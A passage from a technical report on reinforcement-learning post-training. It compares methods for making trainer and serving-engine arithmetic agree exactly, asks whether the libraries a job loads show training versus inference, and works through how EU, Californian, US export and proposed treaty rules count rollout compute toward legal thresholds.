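The contract divides the forward pass into regions, each handled by one kernel. For every region, it specifies the kernel to use in the trainer, in prefill and in decode. It also fixes the details that affect rounding, such as the precision of intermediate results and the number of parts in each sum. Before adding a kernel to the contract, the developers test that it gives identical results in all the cases it has to cover.

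Each engine then computes three SHA-256 digests of the contract, which are short codes that change if any of the text they cover changes. The digests for the model's structure and its arithmetic must match between the engines. The third covers settings that don't affect the results, such as how much memory to reserve, and may differ. Software in each engine also checks the installed kernels, and won't run a kernel on a number of GPUs that the developers haven't tested it with.

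To handle different layouts, IsoExec adds partial sums in a fixed tree, as Zhang, Ding and colleagues had proposed. For four partial sums the order is always

(a + b) + (c + d).

One GPU can do all three additions. With two GPUs, the first computes a + b, the second computes c + d, and they add the results. The answer is the same because the order of the additions doesn't change.

The tree isn't enough for models with linear attention, which replaces the growing key-value cache in some layers with a fixed-size summary of the text. Engines normally update this summary one token at a time in decode, but process many tokens in parallel in training and prefill. The two methods round differently. TorchTitan's developers had used the token-by-token method for every forward pass, which Jiang says made maths training two to three times slower and training on agent tasks about five times slower. IsoExec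 first computes the summary at regular points in the text, then works forward from all those points in parallel. In decode, it resets the summary at the same points.

The table gives the time for one such layer, compared with the usual mixture of methods, which is fast but not exact.

| Stage | Token by token everywhere | In parallel chunks everywhere | IsoExec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, forward and backward | 4.42 times | 1.00 times | 1.43 times |
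| Prefill | 4.31 times | 1.00 times | 1.67 times |
| Decode | 1.00 times | 36.6 times | 1.38 times |

In a test with a 35-billion-weight Qwen model on eight H100s, IsoExec lengthened a full RL step by 25 per cent, from 1,225 seconds to 1,534. Generation slowed by 31 per cent and training by 19 per cent. The mismatch disappeared in the operations the contract covered, but Jiang found no meaningful improvement in the reward over 50 steps.

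### Unimatch and different layouts

IsoExec still requires both engines to add numbers in the same order, which rules out some ways of dividing the work. For instance, a trainer may divide a long answer among GPUs according to its final length, but the serving engine doesn't know that length while generating the answer. In November 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University presented Unimatch as a way to avoid this restriction. It changes the arithmetic so that the order of addition doesn't affect the result.

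Where possible, Unimatch has each GPU compute some of the sums completely instead of computing a part of every sum. The GPUs then put their results side by side, without any further addition. This requires more communication, but much of it can happen while the GPUs are still computing.

Where the sums have to be split, Unimatch converts the partial results to whole numbers before adding them. Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, as long as the total isn't too large for the format. In the earlier example, with 0.0078125 as the unit, the sum becomes

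256 + 1 + 1 = 258,

which always converts back to 2.015625. The difficulty is choosing the unit. Every GPU has to use the same one before it has seen all the numbers, and a poor choice would lose precision or make the total too large. Unimatch therefore calculates the unit from information that the GPU already has.

Zhu and colleagues tested Unimatch with vLLM and Megatron on 64 H20 GPUs. The engines divided the 30-billion-weight Qwen model differently, but over 300 training steps they gave identical probabilities for all 16.6 billion generated tokens. The unmodified engines gave different probabilities for 88.2 per cent of tokens. Across two models, an RL step took between 2 per cent less time and 4 per cent more with Unimatch than without it. The run with Unimatch ended with 36.7 per cent accuracy on the maths competition, while the run with the unmodified engines had collapsed.

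Unimatch has other drawbacks. It consists of about 43,000 lines of code, and it raised the trainer's peak memory use by 21 to 34 per cent in a long training step. A new type of layer may need new kernels in both engines. The guarantee holds only between GPUs that round each instruction identically, which could exclude a run like INTELLECT-2, where contributors used many kinds of hardware.

### Is exact agreement worth the cost?

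IsoExec's 50-step test may have been too short to show a benefit. In the Unimatch experiment, the exact and ordinary runs performed almost equally for the first 120 steps. The ordinary run then fell slightly behind, and collapsed only after about step 220. Each run was done only once, so the precise timing means little, but the result shows that a short test can't rule out a later collapse.

Marek and Ryabinin consider it impractical to remove the mismatch completely because doing so would make rollouts much less efficient. Their argument is strongest when developers deliberately reduce the precision of rollouts. In the large test of vLLM's new interface, the rollout servers used an eight-bit model and the trainer used a sixteen-bit one. To get identical results, the developers would have had to give up the eight-bit format or reproduce its rounding in the trainer. NVIDIA also accepts some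 mismatch. It averages the factor by which the two engines' probabilities differ and typically considers a value below 1.03 to 1.05 acceptable.

Partial agreement between trainer and serving engine may also be enough. In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) changed only where the trainer rounded its results in the code that encodes each token's position. This prevented collapse in all four of their Qwen-family models, which had 1.5 to 8 billion weights, and slowed the training computation by only about 1 to 2 per cent.

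Zhu and colleagues draw a different conclusion from their own measurements. When they restored one ordinary way of combining partial results in Unimatch, the mismatch usually returned to more than 90 per cent of its original size. Changing one number by the smallest possible amount caused most of the usual mismatch in later tokens.

The two sets of results are compatible. Ke and colleagues' change reduced the average mismatch by only 3 to 22 per cent in the three models they measured, yet training became stable. The amount of mismatch may therefore matter less than whether the errors are consistently in one direction, which would fit the argument about drift. But Ke and colleagues did not test a mixture-of-experts model, so their fix might not be enough for the larger model in the Unimatch experiment.

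Asynchronous RL adds another source of error because the rollouts come from older weights. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* that exact kernels are still worthwhile, because importance sampling can handle the gradual change in the weights but not the irregular differences between kernels. With exact kernels, they trained stably for 20,000 updates without limiting the importance weights. They also report learning from answers generated with weights 64 versions old. Matching the kernels reduced rollout throughput by 8.7 per cent on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, much less than the slowdown in the first TorchTitan test.

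According to Zhu and colleagues, most production systems currently accept the mismatch and correct for it, and developers use exact systems mainly to find out why a run is failing. veRL has a related setting, full determinism, which makes repeated runs identical but typically reduces throughput by 10 to 30 per cent. veRL's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* recommends it only for debugging, testing and research. Developers want reproducible results to keep training stable, but such results could also help outsiders check an operator's declarations. If other teams can repeat Unimatch's results, speed will no longer be a strong argument against exact agreement, at least where both engines use the same precision and similar GPUs.

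### What the engines still do differently

Even the exact systems keep the two engines separate. Zhang and colleagues at Google say merging them is unnecessary because separate engines can run the same forward computation. IsoExec keeps vLLM's request scheduler and key-value cache manager separate from Megatron's training software. TorchTitan also generates its rollouts with vLLM and has to copy the new weights into it after each update.

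The guarantee of identical results covers only the forward pass. The serving engine has no backward pass, so it computes no gradients for the trainer to match. In Unimatch, some gradients still depend on how the trainer divides a text among its GPUs, as they do in ordinary training, but this does not create a mismatch between the trainer and the serving engine.

Even when they share kernels, the trainer holds optimizer state in memory and the serving engine holds a key-value cache. Jiang gives this difference as one reason the two engines divide the model differently.

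A forward kernel that once suggested serving can now also appear in a trainer, but a process that updates weights still has to compute gradients and run an optimizer.

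## What loaded libraries still show about a job

Sorting jobs by their libraries relies on three premises:

1. Training and inference need different libraries.
2. A job loads only the libraries it uses.
3. A job has one type.

If all three premises are true, the libraries a job loads show whether it is training or inference. The premises were never strictly true, but they were close enough when most jobs either trained a model on fixed texts or answered users. RL post-training and co-serving make all three less accurate.

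A record of libraries can also be incomplete or false, but that is a separate problem. To test the argument, we assume the record lists every library that every process in a job loaded, under its real name.

### Eight kinds of job

The table lists typical libraries for eight kinds of job. All eight also load PyTorch, and a job that loads vLLM could load SGLang instead. Offline evaluation runs a model on a fixed set of test questions. In synthetic data generation, a model writes text that developers later use to train a model, often a different one.

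| Job | Libraries besides PyTorch | Does the job compute weight changes? | Do its outputs feed an update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Megatron, DeepSpeed or TorchTitan; possibly none with FSDP | Yes | Yes, its predictions go into the loss |
| Public chat service | vLLM | No | Not usually, but the operator may train on the conversations |
| Colocated RL | An RL framework, vLLM, and Megatron or FSDP | Yes | Yes |
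| Rollout server | vLLM, sometimes an RL framework | No, it copies in the trainer's new weights | Yes |
| Separate RL trainer | An RL framework, Megatron or FSDP, often vLLM | Yes | Yes, its probabilities go into the loss |
| Co-serving | vLLM and the co-serving system's own code | Yes, for an adapter | Users' answers don't, but training examples do |
| Offline evaluation | vLLM, sometimes an RL framework | No | No |
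| Synthetic data generation | vLLM, sometimes an RL framework | No | Yes, in a later job |

A chat service, a rollout server, an evaluation and a synthetic data job can all load the same libraries, vLLM and PyTorch. None of them computes weight changes, so all four are inference in the narrow sense, and a reader would classify them correctly from the list of libraries. In the wide sense, the rollout server and the synthetic data job are training and the other two usually aren't, but a reader can't tell them apart from identical lists.

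The narrow sense has a problem case too, since a co-serving job's list can be almost identical to a chat service's.

The argument still works for pre-training and for ordinary chat services, the two cases it was based on.

### Do training and inference need different libraries?

In the wide sense, they don't. Generating rollouts is training, and it needs exactly what a chat service needs.

The libraries a job loads are some evidence of whether it is training or inference, because computing gradients takes code that generating text does not. But a small job can do both with PyTorch alone. Developers add Megatron or vLLM mainly because their models are large or their users need fast responses.

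Training engines also do inference. veRL's *0.7 release blog* (2026) describes the common interface veRL uses to control FSDP, Megatron and VeOmni. A single function runs the forward and backward passes, and a setting skips the backward pass. RL jobs use that setting to recompute token probabilities and to run frozen reference models.

Some developers have gone further and built one engine for both training and inference. Moritz and Griggs (2025) call SkyRL tx "a unified training and inference engine". It lets people run their own version of Tinker, a Thinking Machines Lab service that trains models on remote GPUs at the user's command. If such engines became standard, the name of the engine would no longer distinguish training from inference. That hasn't happened yet, and the release that Moritz and Griggs announced also added the option of generating text with vLLM, which suggests that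 a specialised serving engine is still useful even for a system that can run without one.

The libraries a job loads still tend to show whether it is training or inference. Some libraries are common in large-scale training but of little use in large-scale serving, so a job that loads Megatron but no serving engine is very probably training.

### Does a job load only what it uses?

vLLM is the clearest counterexample. The package page for vLLM 0.21.0 (2026) describes it as a library for inference and serving, but the same page lists PyTorch 2.11.0 as a requirement. PyTorch can compute gradients and includes ready-made optimizers such as Adam. Every vLLM server therefore carries the basic tools for training a model and, in ordinary use, leaves them alone.

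An operator can't easily switch vLLM to another version of PyTorch, let alone one without the training parts. When a user on vLLM's forum asked whether it would work with PyTorch 2.9.1 instead of 2.9.0, the reply was that even this small change might break it, because vLLM's compiled code is tied to particular PyTorch versions (*Hard dependency on Torch 2.9.0*).

The requirements of vLLM 0.21.0 also include packages for handling sound and images, which a text-only service may never need. They include the packages that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for sending requests to their models, although vLLM runs models on the operator's hardware. A process might never load some of these packages, and those would not appear in a list of its loaded libraries.

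But even a perfect list of loaded libraries would show PyTorch in a vLLM server, and vLLM in a trainer that uses vLLM's code to send weights. In both cases, the list shows what the process could do but doesn't establish what it did.

### Does a job have one type?

A colocated RL job plainly has two types in the narrow sense, training and inference. The premise that each job has one type could still hold for processes, since veRL and vLLM's example of colocated RL both run the trainer and the server as separate processes.

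That only helps if someone keeps a record for each process. XALT, the older tracking tool, gives supercomputer staff "job-level information about the libraries and executables" that people use, according to *XALT*, a page from the tool's developer, the Texas Advanced Computing Center. At that level, both engines appear under one job.

Some processes also do more than one type of work. FlexLLM trains and serves models in a single program, and the INTELLECT-3 servers answered test questions between rollouts.

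The generating half of an RL job also resembles a public service more than it used to. Older versions of veRL could send the serving engine a whole batch of prompts. Version 0.7 removed that mode and runs the engine as a server that receives requests one at a time, much as an ordinary chat service does. Its developers made the change because models increasingly learn from tasks with many turns, such as using a tool and reading the result, and because sending requests individually keeps the GPUs busier.

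A rule could let a job have several types instead of assuming it has only one. That would be accurate for colocated RL, where the loaded libraries would show both training and inference. It wouldn't help with a separate rollout server, whose loaded libraries show no sign of training.

### How much a library changes the odds

The argument fails as a proof, but a library can still be useful evidence. The likelihood ratio measures how useful:

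likelihood ratio = (share of training jobs with the finding) ÷ (share of other jobs with the finding).

A ratio above 1 is evidence for training, below 1 is evidence against it, and exactly 1 is no evidence either way. The ratio for PyTorch is close to 1, since all eight jobs in the table load it. Basic Python packages also have ratios close to 1. In the SIREN trial on LUMI, Jakobsche and colleagues found that all three users who ran Python had imported heapq and struct.

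To use the ratio, multiply it by the odds before the finding:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, of which 400 are training in the wide sense and 600 are not. Before RL becomes common, 20 of the 400 training jobs are RL jobs, and afterwards 240 of the 400 are. In both periods, 80 per cent of the RL jobs load vLLM and 40 per cent load veRL, while the other training jobs load neither. Of the 600 jobs that aren't training, 480 load vLLM. Before RL becomes common, one of those 480 also loads veRL to evaluate models, and afterwards twelve do.

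| Finding | Training jobs with it (of 400) | Other jobs with it (of 600) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a job with the finding is training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM loaded, before | 16 | 480 | 0.05 | 3% |
| vLLM loaded, after | 192 | 480 | 0.6 | 29% |
| veRL loaded, before | 8 | 1 | 12 | 89% |
| veRL loaded, after | 96 | 12 | 12 | 89% |

For vLLM before RL becomes common, the ratio is

(16 ÷ 400) ÷ (480 ÷ 600) = 0.04 ÷ 0.8 = 0.05.

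The odds that a job is training start at 400 to 600, or 0.67. Finding vLLM multiplies them by 0.05, giving 0.033, or a chance of about 3 per cent. An inspector who treated every job with vLLM as inference would be wrong about 16 jobs out of 496. After RL becomes common, the same inspector would be wrong about 192 out of 672, or 29 per cent. The chance for a job picked at random is 40 per cent, so vLLM still counts slightly against training, but too weakly to classify a job by it.

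veRL keeps its value because the example assumes that both uses of it grow twelvefold. If evaluation with veRL grew faster than training with it, the ratio would fall. The "before" figure is also fragile, because one more evaluation job would cut it from 12 to 6. A real inspector who had seen only nine jobs with veRL should not trust the estimate much.

Finding veRL can help to confirm that a job is training, but not finding it does little to rule training out. After RL becomes common, 304 of the training jobs and 588 of the others don't load it, so the ratio is 0.76 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.78. The chance that a job is training therefore drops only from 40 per cent to 34 if veRL is absent.

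The definition of training changes these results as well. Suppose that 80 of the 240 RL jobs are rollout servers, and that 64 of these load vLLM and 24 load veRL. In the narrow sense they aren't training, so there are now 320 training jobs and 680 others. The ratio for vLLM becomes 0.5, not very different from before. For veRL it falls to

(72 ÷ 320) ÷ (36 ÷ 680) = 4.25,

and the chance that a job with veRL is training falls from 89 per cent to 67. Neither the jobs nor the record has changed.

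An inspector also can't simply multiply the ratios for several libraries. If every job with veRL also loads vLLM, finding vLLM adds no information once the inspector has found veRL. The combined ratio is still 12, but multiplying would give 7.2. These ratios also count every job equally, though a single pre-training run could use more GPUs than the other 999 jobs together. A rule about amounts of compute would therefore have to give jobs different weights.

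### What an RL framework's name reveals

RL has made serving engines a weaker sign of inference, but it has also introduced frameworks, such as veRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, that are the best library evidence of training. These frameworks are a much more specific sign than PyTorch because developers build them to improve models, and a company that only wants to run a chatbot has no reason to load one.

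There are also few enough public RL frameworks that an inspector could easily keep a list of them up to date. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* compares 16 open-source libraries.

A training library's name sometimes appears even on the rollout side. TRL, Hugging Face's library for post-training, can generate rollouts on a separate vLLM server, and the *TRL documentation* has users start that server with a TRL command. The server may then load TRL as well as vLLM, which connects it to a training project even though it computes no gradients.

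Combinations of libraries can further narrow down what a job is doing. According to veRL's installation guide, a user picks one of two serving engines, or can install neither if the job only trains. A veRL job without a serving engine is therefore more likely to be supervised fine-tuning than RL, while a job with one is more likely to be RL or plain generation.

Plain generation is the main source of false alarms. *Generation Config*, from the veRL-based project AlphaApollo, gives commands that start veRL just to generate answers. They run a program in a part of veRL called "trainer", although no training takes place. NVIDIA's RL framework includes an evaluation script that can test a downloaded model the user never trained. Such cases probably make up a small share of the jobs that load these frameworks, but there seem to be no published counts, and the ratio of 12 in the example depends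 entirely on that share.

A framework's name can also correctly identify a project as RL but mislead about what the machine is computing. rLLM, another RL framework, can use Tinker for training, and its instructions cover running it on a computer with no GPU. That computer loads rLLM and directs the RL run, while GPUs elsewhere compute the gradients.

### Private frameworks and rollout servers without one

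A library's name helps identify a job only if the person reading the record recognises it. If a company writes its own RL framework for ordinary business reasons, its record will truthfully list a package that nobody outside the company has heard of. The only familiar names will be PyTorch and perhaps vLLM, which give a likelihood ratio not far from 1 and so do little to distinguish training from inference.

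Supercomputing centres have had this problem for years. Simakov, White and colleagues (2018), in *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD*, studied about six years of jobs on supercomputers funded by the US National Science Foundation. Their ranking of the most heavily used programs covers only "identified, non-proprietary applications", and they note that researchers also run many programs of their own.

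Comparing the program files instead of their names is a partial remedy. Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024) did this in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* with fuzzy hashes, short fingerprints that change only slightly when a file changes slightly. They collected 5,333 program files from 92 scientific applications and trained a classifier on about half of them. The test files included 852 from 19 applications that the classifier had never seen and was supposed to label "unknown". It scored about 90 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses.

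SIREN later used the same kind of fingerprint on LUMI. One user had run a program whose name and location gave no clue to what it was, but its fingerprints matched those of a known copy of icon, a weather and climate program. The libraries it loaded were consistent with that match. This is a good result for library evidence, but it depended on having a known copy. There may be no known copy of a private RL framework, and the type of workload would then remain unknown.

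Separate rollout servers are a bigger gap, because they can lack a framework's name even when the framework is public. vLLM's *External Rollout Engines Roadmap* explains how to use vime, an RL framework, with serving engines that are already running. vime connects to these engines, so they don't need to load it. If vime can't reach them through NCCL, it can pass new weights through a shared disk, and between data centres it can send only the changes.

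Other projects also make this kind of separation easy. Hao and colleagues mention that SkyRL's trainer connects to its serving engines over HTTP, the protocol of ordinary web traffic. SGLang's guide for RL systems has the motto "Be a library, not a framework", meaning that any framework can call SGLang's functions.

A separate server can still show the name, because veRL starts its own rollout servers, and they may load veRL code wherever they run. But large runs have the most to gain from separation. veRL's release blog describes its fully separated mode as essential for large-scale training, and gives 128 or more GPUs as an example. A rule aimed at the largest projects would therefore often have to deal with rollout machines separate from the trainer.

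In such a run, the framework's name may appear only on the trainer's side, which can be the smaller one, as it was for INTELLECT-3. With a similar split, an inspector could correctly identify the training run from its libraries while almost three-quarters of its GPUs still looked like a public inference service. The inspector would need to know that the two jobs belong together, which a longer list of libraries from the rollout machines wouldn't show.

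### Finer software signs

Records of settings and of function calls, which XALT can make, can separate some of the jobs that share a list of libraries.

veRL's interface to its training engines shows which functions matter. One creates the model and its optimizer, another runs the forward and backward passes, and a third runs the optimizer step. A vLLM server has PyTorch's optimizers available but normally no reason to create one, so the creation of an optimizer is much better evidence of training than the presence of PyTorch. It isn't conclusive, because a process could create an optimizer at the start and then run only forward passes. A backward pass is not conclusive either. Researchers also compute gradients to find out which words in a prompt influenced an answer, and they leave the weights alone. The optimizer step is the best sign of the three, because in the narrow sense it is almost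 the definition of training.

None of these functions runs on a rollout server. The most useful evidence there is whether the server is configured to receive new weights. vLLM's documentation describes the settings for this as "Configuration for weight transfer during RL training", and an ordinary chat service can leave them out.

vLLM can also report the current version label of its weights on request. If the label went from "7" to "8" to "9" in one afternoon, the server would very probably be taking part in an RL run. But the operator chooses the labels, vLLM doesn't check them, and one command changes the label without changing the weights. The label is really a small software declaration.

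| Software fact | What it helps to separate | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer created | Trainers from servers | The process may never use it |
| Backward pass run | Trainers from servers | Researchers also compute gradients to study a fixed model |
| Optimizer step run | Jobs that change weights from jobs that don't | It also counts minor updates, such as those to a draft model |
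| vLLM engine started | Servers from trainers that load vLLM only to send weights | It is the same whatever the answers are for |
| Weight transfer configured | Rollout servers from ordinary ones | Operators can use it to deploy a new model, and some rollout servers read new weights from disk instead |

These facts are harder to collect than a list of libraries. XALT works by intercepting the program that launches jobs and the linker, which joins compiled code into a program. PyTorch users normally create an optimizer in a line of Python, which a tool built for compiled programs might miss. In-house optimizers are also a problem because they can have unfamiliar names.

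Classifying a job from GPU telemetry doesn't require a software record. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings such as power draw and memory use to tell training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. However, they list no RL post-training among their training runs, which are supervised, data-parallel, fully sharded and LoRA runs, plus runs meant to escape detection.

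For training in the narrow sense, a record of optimizer steps would settle most cases that a list of libraries leaves open. Training in the wide sense is harder to identify. Weight transfer is good evidence about rollout servers, but a synthetic data job has no trainer to receive weights from. It loads a fixed model, writes its answers to a file and stops. An offline evaluation does the same, and the difference between them depends on how somebody later uses the file.

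## What rules on training count and where declared software enters

An offline evaluation and a synthetic data job can run identical software, so whether a rule on training covers either one depends on how the rule defines training. Most such rules count arithmetic operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes disagreement about whether to count only pre-training or also post-training and inference. Much of RL post-training is inference, so whether a large RL run exceeds a legal limit can depend on which operations count.

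### The rules and their current status

The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations for systemic risk. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, also uses a lower figure of 10^23 as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Both figures appear in the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

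These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a developer who ignores them takes a risk.

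California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and is now in force. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which took more than 10^26 operations to train. These developers must publish a report with each new model they release, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

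The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of AI chips. Under its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a supplier may need a licence if it knows that a cloud company will use its chips to train models for firms based in China, Macau or certain other countries, and that the models are for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The statement sets no threshold for the number of computing operations. A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded* notes that BIS issued the statement and its companion documents as guidance, not as official rules.

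The strictest limits are in a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require monitoring of training runs that use 10^22 operations or more, which sixteen H100 GPUs can do in about a week. It would also prohibit post-training above 10^23 operations on models that existed before the agreement. Many of those models have openly released weights, so governments couldn't stop people from using them, but MIRI thinks governments could stop people from changing them very much.

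### Reinforcement learning counts as training

None of these documents limits training to pre-training. SB 53 is the most explicit, since its compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification (AGORA's copy of the act, *California SB 53*, 2025).

The AI Act also treats RL as training. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, lists RL among the methods for training general-purpose models, as quoted in a European Commission consultation paper (2025). The less precise BIS definition describes training as using optimization algorithms to judge the quality of a program's outputs and improve its performance. That fits RL at least as well as pre-training, since RL scores whole answers. MIRI's draft has a separate limit for post-training, and RL is one of the main kinds of post-training.

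So the updates in an RL run count under all of them, but the rollouts are a harder question.

### Whether rollouts count

The Commission's guidelines come closest to settling what counts as training compute, but they define it in two ways. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, a developer has to add up all the compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The broader definition is based on another recital of the Act, which lists synthetic data generation alongside pre-training and fine-tuning.

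The annex that explains these definitions doesn't mention RL, but its explanation of how to count synthetic data fits rollouts well. If a model learns from generated data that isn't public, the developer should count the forward passes that produced the data, including any data the developer threw away. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and all 100 count.

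Under the broader definition, rollouts almost certainly count, because they are generated data that a model learns from and developers usually keep them private. By the same reasoning, a group of eight GRPO answers would count even if all eight were wrong and the model learned nothing from them. So would the answers that INTELLECT-3's framework discarded because the weights that generated them were too old.

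Rollouts probably don't count under the narrower definition. A rollout affects the weights only after the trainer has processed it, so it is hard to call its contribution direct. The Commission also discusses generated data only when explaining the broader definition. A regulator could reply that an RL update is impossible without rollouts, but the same is true of the synthetic data in any fine-tuning run that relies on it.

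SB 53 doesn't mention rollouts or synthetic data, but the total has to include computing "for" reinforcement learning, which would ordinarily cover generating rollouts. Including them seems the better reading, though a developer close to the threshold would have a reason to dispute it. Synthetic data for a later model is less clear, because generating it is neither reinforcement learning nor fine-tuning.

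California could settle the question soon. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. The National Law Review expects this review to change the law's scope over time. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Rollouts make both harder, because a developer doesn't know in advance how long the model's answers will become, and an outsider may see only what looks like an inference service.

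Whether generating rollouts is training may not matter under the BIS statement, because it also covers Americans and American companies that provide a service they know may assist the training. A US company that knowingly rented out rollout servers for such a run would be assisting it, even if its servers never computed a gradient.

| Rule | Threshold | RL updates | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 operations | Count | Probably don't count |
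| Commission guidelines, systemic risk | 10^25 operations | Count | Almost certainly count |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Count | Probably count |
| BIS statement | None, since it depends on what a supplier knows | Count | Covered at least as assistance, if a US person provides them |

### Gradients that don't count

The Commission also lists compute that developers may leave out of the broader total. Some of it is training in the narrow sense, including the training of auxiliary models such as reward models and value functions. PPO's critic is a value function, so developers don't have to count the compute used to train it, even though that training requires a training engine, backward passes and an optimizer.

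This weakens the best software evidence from the previous section, a record of optimizer steps. The record would show the critic's training, which doesn't count, but not the rollout servers' forward passes, which do. In HybridFlow's fastest arrangement for 13-billion-weight models on 128 GPUs, 32 of the GPUs were assigned to the critic.

Evaluation doesn't count either. The INTELLECT-3 servers answered test questions between rollouts, so a developer using this definition would have to separate evaluation from the other work done by the same process. The RL framework could do that, since it tracks which requests were tests.

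Developers can also leave out exploratory research that improves a model only through what people learned from it. If a team abandons an RL run and uses the experience to design a better one, the abandoned run may not count, even though both runs could use the same software. A failed experiment whose results nobody uses does not count, but rejected samples do if they were part of producing the samples that the model learned from.

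Publicly accessible synthetic data is another exception, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Read literally, this exception would let a developer reduce its total by publishing its rollouts. That is very unlikely to be the intention, since the developer knows which data it generated.

The annex doesn't discuss answers that a company generates for customers and later trains on, as Cursor does. These answers contributed to the model's capabilities, which is the Commission's general test. But the recital behind that test concerns activities *intended* to improve a model before its deployment, and Cursor would have generated most of these answers anyway. If they all counted, a company could cross the threshold partly because it had many customers.

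### Generation's share of the operations

The size of the disagreement depends on how many operations the rollouts take, and a simple formula gives a good first estimate. Let N be the number of active parameters, the weights the model uses for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, N is much smaller than the total number of parameters.

Generating a token takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of active weights, because the forward pass uses each active weight in about one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token also requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass because it computes gradients for both the weights and each layer's input. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token. The Commission uses the same figure, estimating training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training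 tokens.

If the model generates k tokens for every token it trains on, generation's share of the operations is

2kN ÷ (2kN + 6N) = 2k ÷ (2k + 6).

| Tokens generated per token trained on (k) | Generation's share of operations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 4 | 57% |
| 16 | 84% |

The value of k is 1 if the trainer uses every answer once. It is higher if the trainer discards answers, for instance because they are stale or because every answer in the group got the same score. It is lower if the trainer uses the same answers several times, as some methods do. With four passes over every answer, k is 0.25 and generation's share falls to about 8 per cent.

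INTELLECT-2 gives a rough idea of how high k can be. Its rollout machines did about four and a half times as much arithmetic as the trainer, which by this formula corresponds to a k of 13.5. Rollouts usually take up a larger share of the time than of the operations, because decoding leaves much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused.

### One run, two totals

As an example, suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters, its RL run trains on a trillion tokens, and k is 4. This would be a very large run, but the figures are easy to follow.

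- Updates: 6 × 10^11 operations per token × 10^12 tokens = 6 × 10^23 operations.
- Rollouts: 2 × 10^11 operations per token × 4 × 10^12 tokens = 8 × 10^23 operations.
- Whole run: 1.4 × 10^24 operations.

If a rule set a limit of 10^24 operations, this run would be over it only if rollouts counted.

A limit of that size can arise under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. If the original model took 3 × 10^24 operations to train, the limit for the modification is 10^24. A model of that size is well below the threshold for systemic risk, so the narrower definition applies. The run above would then probably count as only 6 × 10^23 operations, and the company could avoid a provider's duties even though it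 used nearly half as much compute as the original developer.

Rollouts can also push a model over California's much higher threshold of 10^26 operations. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for RL updates, the total without rollouts is 9 × 10^25, just under the threshold. With a k of 4, rollouts add about 2.7 × 10^25, which brings the total to 1.17 × 10^26 and makes the model a frontier model.

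MIRI's draft bases its limits on operations because they are relatively easy to define and measure. That is true for pre-training, but two inspectors could measure the RL run in the example correctly and report totals that differ by a factor of 2.3 if only one of them counted rollouts. With 100 billion active parameters and a k of 4, a limit of 10^23 operations would allow post-training on about 167 billion tokens if only updates counted, and about 71 billion if rollouts counted too.

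The Commission allows an estimate to be wrong by up to 30 per cent of the reported figure. Suppose an RL run made up the whole total and the developer reported only the updates, leaving out the rollouts. Under the broader definition, the error would be 2k ÷ 6 of the reported figure, which passes 30 per cent once k is above 0.9. Even a run that used every answer once (k = 1) would exceed the limit. In practice pre-training is also part of the total, so the error is smaller when RL is only a modest share of it.

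### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts the same amount of compute for every token, but attention uses more compute per token as a text gets longer. The extra is small for short answers, but it can add a good deal to both generation and training when answers run to tens of thousands of tokens.

It also leaves out tokens that the model processes but doesn't generate. The serving engine has to process every prompt and, for an agent, the results from its tools, such as file contents or program output. In a long agent task, these tokens may outnumber the ones the model generates.

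The work of PPO's reward model, reference model and critic is missing too. The trainer may also run the main model forward again to recompute the old probabilities, which adds 2N operations per token. With a k of 4, that would increase the total and reduce generation's share from 57 to 50 per cent.

Speculative decoding makes generation faster but takes more arithmetic per token. In the earlier example, with four proposed tokens and an acceptance rate of 80 per cent, the main model does the arithmetic for five tokens in each pass but produces only about 3.4, so each token it keeps takes about 3N operations instead of 2N. With a k of 4, generation's share of operations rises to about 67 per cent, not counting the draft model's work.

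With LoRA, the compute needed to train on a token is closer to 4N than 6N, because the frozen weights need no gradients of their own. With a k of 4, generation's share is again about 67 per cent.

Most of these details are in the developer's logs, so the developer can estimate the total much more accurately than the formula does. An outsider who doesn't know k can say little about the total.

### Estimating operations from GPU hours

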